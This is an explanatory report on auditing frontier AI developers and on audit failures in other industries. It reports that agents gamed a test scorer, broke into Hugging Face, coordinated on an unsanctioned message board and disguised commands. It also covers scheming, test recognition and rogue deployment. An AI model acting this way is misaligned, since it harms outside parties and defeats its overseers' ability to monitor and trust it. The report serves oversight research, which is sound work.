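A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, can obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate like any other organisation. But an outside body cannot check the model itself the way a notified body checks face-recognition software, because the model has no single purpose to check against. Outside specialists instead test what the model can do and how it behaves, and a few have begun to check whether the company's safety claims are true. Most of this work is voluntary, and the companies have largely set its terms.

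### Why a general-purpose model is hard to certify

To test the scoring tool, a tester collects job applications, agrees on the right scores and counts the errors. A general-purpose model may score applications, answer medical questions and write software, so testers can learn little about its other uses from its error rate in one. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less accurate as testers move from testing a model to testing the system around it, and then several agents working together.

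Developers also replace frontier models often, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years. They can alter the software around a model in a day by loosening a filter, rewriting the model's standing instructions or giving it a new tool. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this configuration drift. An assessor's findings may therefore be out of date before the report appears.

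Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests for "scheming", in which a model pretends to follow its developers' goals while pursuing others. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, developed a method to reduce scheming, but test recognition may confound the results, because a model may behave well only because it notices the test. Human reviewers are also more careful when tested, but testers can detect this from their reading times, and they have no equally simple check for a model.

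Test results are also easy to over-read. An Apollo Research assessment dated 9 July 2026, listed on its *Scheming research* page, found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models used for comparison. Two days later, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined other OpenAI agents in an attack on another company. The attack does not prove Apollo wrong, because Apollo had compared models without declaring any of them safe, and OpenAI had switched off some of the model's safeguards for the exercise that led to the attack. But a customer who treated Apollo's result as a safety certificate would have been badly misled.

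Much of the evidence is inside the company. In November 2026, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The acceleration became clear only with data from unreleased models.

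### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed plan so far for auditing frontier developers. It is the founding framework of AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Several of the framework's co-authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo, so they would benefit from demand for audits.

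Under the proposal, auditors use non-public information to verify the company's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. If auditors only verified claims, a company could pass by claiming little, which is also a weakness of management system audits.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as an agent deleting critical files; failures of information security, such as theft of a model; and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. They checked these categories against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database. The categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. The proposal leaves out wider social effects such as economic upheaval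 and the gradual loss of human skills.

The auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. The paper calls this an abstraction error. For example, auditors might find the public chatbot well protected while employees use a more capable version with fewer restrictions. Or a company might guard its public product well but carelessly store its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief could then copy the weights and run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditors had checked.

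Auditors look at models and systems, computing hardware and governance. Hardware records can reveal an undisclosed training run, because training a large model takes a lot of computing power. Governance records and interviews show who decides on a release and whether commercial pressure influences the decision.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Duration | Access | Auditors | What they could still miss |
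|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, including its written reasoning and with some filters off; some internal documents; key staff | One organisation or a small team | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; staff in several departments | Accredited organisations | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
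| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Several accredited auditors, whom the company does not pay | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, unannounced visits | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

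The levels describe how far a reader can trust the auditors' conclusion. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, so advertising an "AAL-2 audit" does not show whether the findings were good. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests and can confirm, for instance, that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. Both levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditors.

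Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They did not consider AAL-3 and AAL-4, the two highest levels, feasible yet, but guessed that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. They estimated that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but called these figures very uncertain.

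### Giving auditors access without leaking secrets

Companies have good reasons to limit access, since a leaked training method would help competitors and stolen weights could help criminals or hostile states. The proposal borrows most of its protections from other industries. Auditors can work on the company's premises, using monitored devices it issues. A few of them can read the most sensitive files under a strict nondisclosure agreement and report only their conclusions to the rest of the team, as "clean teams" do when one company considers buying another. For material that no outsider may see, an AI system could write a summary, but the auditors would then depend on the summary's accuracy.

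A more technical option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip in which a test can run without either side seeing the other's data. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to answer them. MINT Lab describes an evaluation in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The staff expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

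If the company refuses to hand something over without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditors to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. The public would get a summary or redacted report, while the company's board and in some cases regulators would get the full text.

### Testing a model and auditing a safety plan

Most leading developers have a written safety plan, which typically commits the company to measure its models' dangerous abilities and to add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Tests can show whether a model crosses the threshold. Auditors of the plan check whether the company ran the promised tests on the right version of the model at the right time, and whether it then did what it had promised.

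A company's plan might allow employees to use a model with strong hacking skills only after the company has tightened security. A tester could discover the hacking skills by giving the model suitable tasks, but only someone with access to logs and staff could discover that employees had already been using the model for six weeks without the tighter security. How dangerous a model is therefore does not show whether the company follows its plan.

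Outsiders can also review the company's own reasoning about risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, calls this "confirmation" and distinguishes it from assessments that apply independent methods. In an early example, METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

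A later review by METR (2026) was more critical. It found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The review shows that an evaluator can publicly disagree with a company that gives it access, but METR assessed Anthropic's argument and did not audit whether Anthropic had followed its plan.

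Testing a model and auditing a safety plan require different people. Testers need access to the model and specialist knowledge, such as biology or cybersecurity. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo do this work, as do government institutes in the UK and the US. An auditor of a safety plan needs the right to read records and question employees, and must understand AI development well enough to notice a missing record. Accounting firms know how to trace a decision through documents but would need AI specialists, whereas most evaluators have less experience examining a whole organisation. Under the AVERI proposal, a lead auditor would combine both kinds of expertise by hiring subcontractors, and would take responsibility for the result. The Illinois law that requires audits of safety plans from 2028 will create demand for such teams.

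The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The code's main outside check is testing by qualified independent evaluators, which developers that sign the code agree to in addition to running their own tests. A developer may skip the outside test if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It may also skip the test if it looked for a qualified evaluator early and could not find one, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Developers assess for themselves whether they have followed their safety frameworks.

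Until recently, outside evaluators had only shallow access. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary customers, and that most assessments were done once, under confidential contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations of models, and the definition did not mention checking the company's conduct.

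In spring 2026, METR went further and studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them (*Progress Report*, 2026). It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without people knowing. Within weeks of the report, agents at OpenAI had organised themselves on a large scale without permission.

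### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI must exploit a specified software weakness. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and in doing so broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

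Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Around 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

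Two of the investigators work for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research on a contract with METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. The investigators received around 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, plus the contents of the main message board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the internal model or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for whatever they needed.

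Because of this dependence, the investigators spent their first two visits working with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Auditors who rely on such a selection will mostly see what the company already knew to look for. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 records from a broader search.

To check whether the new set was complete, Wijk and colleagues then drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded from this that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any auditor who receives a selection of documents can run the same check by sampling from another source and looking for the matching documents in the selection.

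Many of the records were also too long to read in the time available. They ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 50 hours. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours in total, which is not enough to read even one of the longer records.

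The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that some of these readers had lied. The records were not fully reliable either. About 7% contained commands that an agent had deliberately disguised, although all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

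OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions in advance, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned remedies were adequate. It is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it does not show whether OpenAI kept to its safety plan or solved the problem.

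OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR stated at the top that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators also admitted that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced some of their judgement calls during drafting. They stood by their findings, but the admission shows that an evaluator can feel pressure even when the company does not pay it.

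METR wants such investigations to become routine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that companies log every incident of this kind and study the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work.

### A longer look inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR had access to data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Its central estimate was that the pace had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration"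 at the time.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. Without that evidence, the public has to trust METR's judgement, but METR was free to publish a conclusion unwelcome to the company.

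The findings are also relevant to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety plan that sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed this threshold already, judging from her colleagues' report. This was her own interpretation, not an audit finding. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to the policy.

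### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same, with "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and talk to the people who build it, without having to depend on what the company sends.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a condition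 Accenture does not meet.

In October, Anthropic reached an agreement with METR. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, except to user data, legal material and the design of the models. Elbadil's Arabic news report *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that they have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic has encouraged staff to talk to them as openly as to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove information in categories that Anthropic defined in advance, but METR may state publicly that it has removed something.

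METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Readers of a report about Anthropic should therefore check its author's tier.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had violated policies "on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to working with independent safety organisations. Korbak had been the technical contact for the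 evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

No public evidence settles the matter. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee who helps an evaluator may also break a confidentiality rule. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and an evaluator learns little from frightened employees. A company could reduce this fear by telling staff in writing what they may share with evaluators and by letting them raise concerns without going through their managers.

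### What OpenAI agreed in November

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
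| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings; the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

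Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow a first six-week assessment with a second of about eight weeks in early 2027. OpenAI and METR are also discussing a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how a company can limit a finding without suppressing it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects the report. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

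Critics consider these terms far weaker than employee-like access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual evaluators and choose which staff they speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

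The AVERI proposal places access to internal messages at AAL-3, so an audit without it could still reach AAL-2. The restricted interviews are a greater obstacle to AAL-2, because auditors at that level speak to staff in several departments to learn how the company makes decisions in practice. Zvi also notes that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI has bought or invited deeper tests of its models and safeguards, but it therefore still has no outside audit of its safety plan.

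### Evaluators' funding and capacity

Evaluators depend on the companies in different ways. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but METR acknowledges on its website that companies have given it model access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. Anthropic pays Accenture. OpenAI will use Goodfire's tools in its own research and, according to press reports, considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

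Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator that criticises a company too sharply may not get access again. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that she hears this worry from evaluators. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff and to leave the evaluators in full control of their reports. If several groups had equal access, a company would find it harder to punish one critic. Another proposal, which Anthropic supports, is a common fund from which companies and governments would pay evaluators. An evaluator's next contract would then depend less on a favourable report, a dependence that has caused trouble in other industries. The fund would not guarantee access, however.

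Funding matters more as audits require more work. METR's AI use over six days of the Hugging Face investigation cost about $400,000, as much as Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit. Their estimate may be too low for companies whose agents produce millions of words a day. A nonprofit could hardly afford such an investigation without free credits, but accepting them makes it dependent on the AI company for its tools.

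Skilled auditors are also scarce. CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, and Anthropic and OpenAI use some of the same ones. METR is working with both companies at once and also advises the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models in the EU. Many qualified people have worked for the developers, as Brundage did. The AVERI proposal calls for a waiting period when people move between industry and audit roles. This would protect auditors' independence but make recruitment harder in the short term.

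## How outside audits fail and how the failures are countered

AI evaluators worry about having to audit companies that pay them or control their access. Auditors in older industries have had the same problem for decades, and researchers and courts have documented failures in pollution control, finance, medical devices and hiring. Some regulators have tried remedies, and researchers measured the effect of one in a randomised experiment.

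### When the client chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water, and sends a report to the factory and the regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

The safeguards were strict on paper. The four members of each audit team needed relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor for filing inaccurate reports.

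Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to hire private audit firms. They chose about half of them at random for a reformed scheme with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
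- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of honest measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

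The other factories hired their own auditors as before. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers sent engineers to recheck a sample of these factories too, without warning the auditors.

The rechecks showed that many ordinary audit reports were false. Auditors reported that 93% of the factories with ordinary audits met the limit for particles in smoke, but the rechecks found that only 41% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. In the reformed group, false reports of compliance were about 80% less common. Factories in that group also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator punishes most harshly, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

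Some audit firms worked for both groups at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the reformed factories than at the others. The false reports therefore came more from the incentives than from a few dishonest firms. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but this comparison over time is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison.

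An outsider could have seen two signs of the problem without visiting a factory. First, factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a complete audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost about 40,000, which means many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. Second, 73% of the auditors' particle readings at ordinary factories were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the readings in the rechecks.

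Both signs have equivalents in AI auditing. A customer can ask how many days auditors spent on an ISO/IEC 42001 certification and compare that with the time ISO/IEC 42006 requires. If a certification scheme required a detection rate of 70% and most certified employers reported rates between 71% and 75%, the scheme's owner should repeat some of the tests.

Only part of the Gujarat remedy can be applied to AI audits. Rechecking worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same chimney with the same instruments. A second AI auditor can likewise draw a new sample from a reviewer's log or repeat a seeded-error test. Random assignment is harder to copy because it needs many interchangeable auditors and an authority that can impose them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas only a handful of groups can evaluate frontier models. Random assignment is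 therefore more realistic for audits of hiring tools than for audits of frontier models.

### Competition for lenient auditors

Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest on a much larger scale. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (2026), the AI policy researcher Keller Scholl uses their record to argue against a market of AI auditors. He is responding to a proposal from the nonprofit Fathom. Under the proposal, the government would set safety goals and license independent verification organisations. AI developers could choose one of these organisations and would gain some protection from lawsuits if it certified them. California's SB 813 creates a similar voluntary system.

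Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If an analyst refused to give the top rating, the bank could take its business to another agency. The agency would lose that income immediately, while any penalty for agreeing came years later and was never large enough to threaten its survival. The agencies also had government approval, as the licensed AI auditors would.

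Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite give this account some statistical support. Griffin and Tang found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged bundled loans more accurately than the team closer to the business, and that the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that the ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

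Scholl thinks AI buyers may be even less demanding than investors. A building's owner wants a strict fire inspector because a fire could destroy the building. An employer that buys a scoring tool loses much less when the tool rejects a qualified applicant, and may never find out. The employer might therefore prefer a vendor whose auditor was quick and cheap.

Scholl also rejects random assignment for this kind of market. It would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, but it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors invent better tests. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat partly answers this objection, because it gave auditors a reason to outdo one another even though factories could not choose them. Such a bonus, however, requires an independent measurement to compare with the auditor's. An inspector can produce one for a detection rate, but no agreed measurement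 exists for a claim such as "this model is not hiding its goals", so Scholl's objection is stronger for frontier models.

Financial regulators have tried milder remedies. After accounting scandals such as Enron's, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their audit clients. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which rating agencies would be paid upfront, so that they would not lose the fee by giving a disappointing rating. Three former heads of the US financial regulator argued for requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Experience in Gujarat, which limited auditors to three years per factory, suggests that rotation alone would have achieved little, since the next auditor also wants to please the client. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had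 fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

### Auditors who check too little

An auditor can also miss a serious fault because the agreed scope is too narrow. In October 2002, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) began filling breast implants with an unapproved silicone gel. The German company TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body and had approved its quality system since 1997. French health inspectors discovered the unapproved gel in March 2010, and the authorities advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. PIP went into liquidation two weeks after the inspection, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland for compensation instead.

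In its statement *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland argues that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the implants, and that PIP systematically hid the evidence. The criminal courts accepted that PIP had defrauded TÜV Rheinland as well as the patients.

However, the most telling evidence was in records the auditors had access to. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but recorded making about 20,000 implants with it. TÜV's auditors visited that November and acknowledged checking the purchasing department. TÜV replied that comparing purchases with production was complicated, because PIP bought many materials, made several products and could have been using old stock. Old stock might have explained the gap, but the auditors could have asked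 to see it.

The courts took more than ten years to settle who was responsible:

- **2013**: a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable.
- **2015**: an appeal court cleared it, which meant that hundreds of women would have to repay their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).
- **2017**: the EU's highest court ruled in a German patient's case. The press release *Judgment in Case C-219/15* from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2017) explains that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But if there is evidence that a device may break the rules, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. National law decides whether it owes damages.
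- **2018**: the Cour de cassation annulled the 2015 ruling. The law firm Jones Day (2019) explains that TÜV's subcontractor had said it checked the raw material records, so the court expected further investigation.
- **2021**: the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence upheld TÜV's liability towards 13,456 women and turned away 6,205 who had not proved that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d’Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021)). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports an award of €3,000 each, or about €40 million in total.
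- **2023**: the Cour de cassation agreed that the missing gel purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. It set aside part of the 2021 judgment because the appeal court had dated TÜV's responsibility from 2001, before the fraud began. In a second ruling on the same day, the Cour de cassation rejected another court's view that TÜV had no duty to make such visits before September 2006. A court in Lyon had to reconsider the cases.

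Two rulings in 2024 again held that the certifier could be liable (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*). The manufacturer's fraud does not necessarily protect the certifier, because a court may find that a thorough inspection would have uncovered it (CMS, *French PIP/TÜV decision*).

Under the EU court's rule, an auditor that reads few records will find few warning signs, and so will seldom have to investigate. The remedy was to require audits that don't depend on warning signs. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced audits, for which no established practice existed. The PIP case then heavily influenced the revision of EU medical device law, according to Mezher (2017) in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, and the new regulation requires an unannounced audit at least every five years.

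The case closely parallels certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which also examines how an organisation works rather than each product. Notified bodies under the AI Act have stronger powers, but Annex VII does not mention unannounced visits, and no court has decided whether the duty to follow up warning signs applies to these bodies.

AI auditors could immediately start comparing two records that ought to agree, which TÜV's auditors did not do. For a hiring tool, they could compare the number of rejections sent with the number of files reviewers opened. For a frontier developer, they could compare the computing hours used with the training runs disclosed. The check is only as reliable as the records. PIP's supplier had its own invoices, but an AI company may hold the only copy of its logs and could alter them.

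### Employers who avoid the audit

New York City's rule on hiring tools shows how easily a company can avoid an audit requirement if it decides for itself whether the requirement applies. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 trained students searched the websites of 391 employers for the bias audits and notices that the city requires, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They did this in autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began. Only 18 employers had published an audit, and 13 had a notice telling applicants about the tool. Most of the employers had hired graduates of Cornell University, so the result may not hold for shops or restaurants.

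Other counts are similarly low. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found five companies with public audit results in September 2023. A year later, a public tracker listed 25, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

The researchers could not say that the other 373 employers had broken the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its recruiters' judgement outweighs the score, or might have paid for an audit and kept it private. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York, which is a lawful way to avoid the audit, but nobody knows whether its applicants are treated more fairly as a result.

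The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the traditional warning level for discrimination. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below it. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. One employer took down a report that had shown low ratios for two groups. Employers have a reason to hide bad results, though this evidence does not prove that they do. A published low ratio can help a rejected applicant in court, while the city's fines for one violation could total at most $547,500 a year (365 × $1,500).

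New York City did little to check whether employers complied with its AI hiring law, Local Law 144. New York State's Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city examined 32 companies with published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. It also reports that 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

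The city accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to train staff, use technical experts and ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, citing a lack of resources and saying there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That evidence would be hard to get from complaints, because applicants rarely know that an employer has used a covered tool.

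*Null Compliance* proposes remedies that would leave employers less discretion. The law could cover every tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give the result. Employers could file their audits in a common format in one public register. The city could also set a minimum ratio. The city has adopted none of these remedies, so nobody knows how well they would work.

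The EU has gone some way in this direction. It generally treats recruitment software as high-risk regardless of how much a recruiter relies on it, and its register lets authorities see which providers have claimed an exemption, which New York's authorities cannot do. But providers assess their own recruitment tools, so no outside audit is required.

### Certificates that no longer match the product

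A certificate describes a product on the day of the audit. For more than seven years, TÜV's certificates described implants filled with approved gel, while many of the implants PIP sold contained a different gel. TÜV renewed its approval of PIP's quality system in March 2004 and December 2007 and issued a new design certificate in May 2009. Renewal did not reveal the substitution because the auditors kept checking the same documents, which PIP had prepared for them.

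PIP had to deceive its auditors, but an AI company can make its certificate out of date just by improving its product. Suppose a vendor updates its scoring tool every month during a three-year certificate. The initial audit and two yearly surveillance audits would examine at most three of the 36 versions.

A buyer can check whether an audit covers the current system by comparing the version number in the test report with the version in use. The usual remedy for outdated audits is an expiry date. New York City requires a new bias audit every year, but the Comptroller found that the city did not routinely monitor the dates, so an employer with an old audit ran little risk. The AI Act's notified-body procedure relies on the provider to report changes, which works only if the provider recognises that a change matters.

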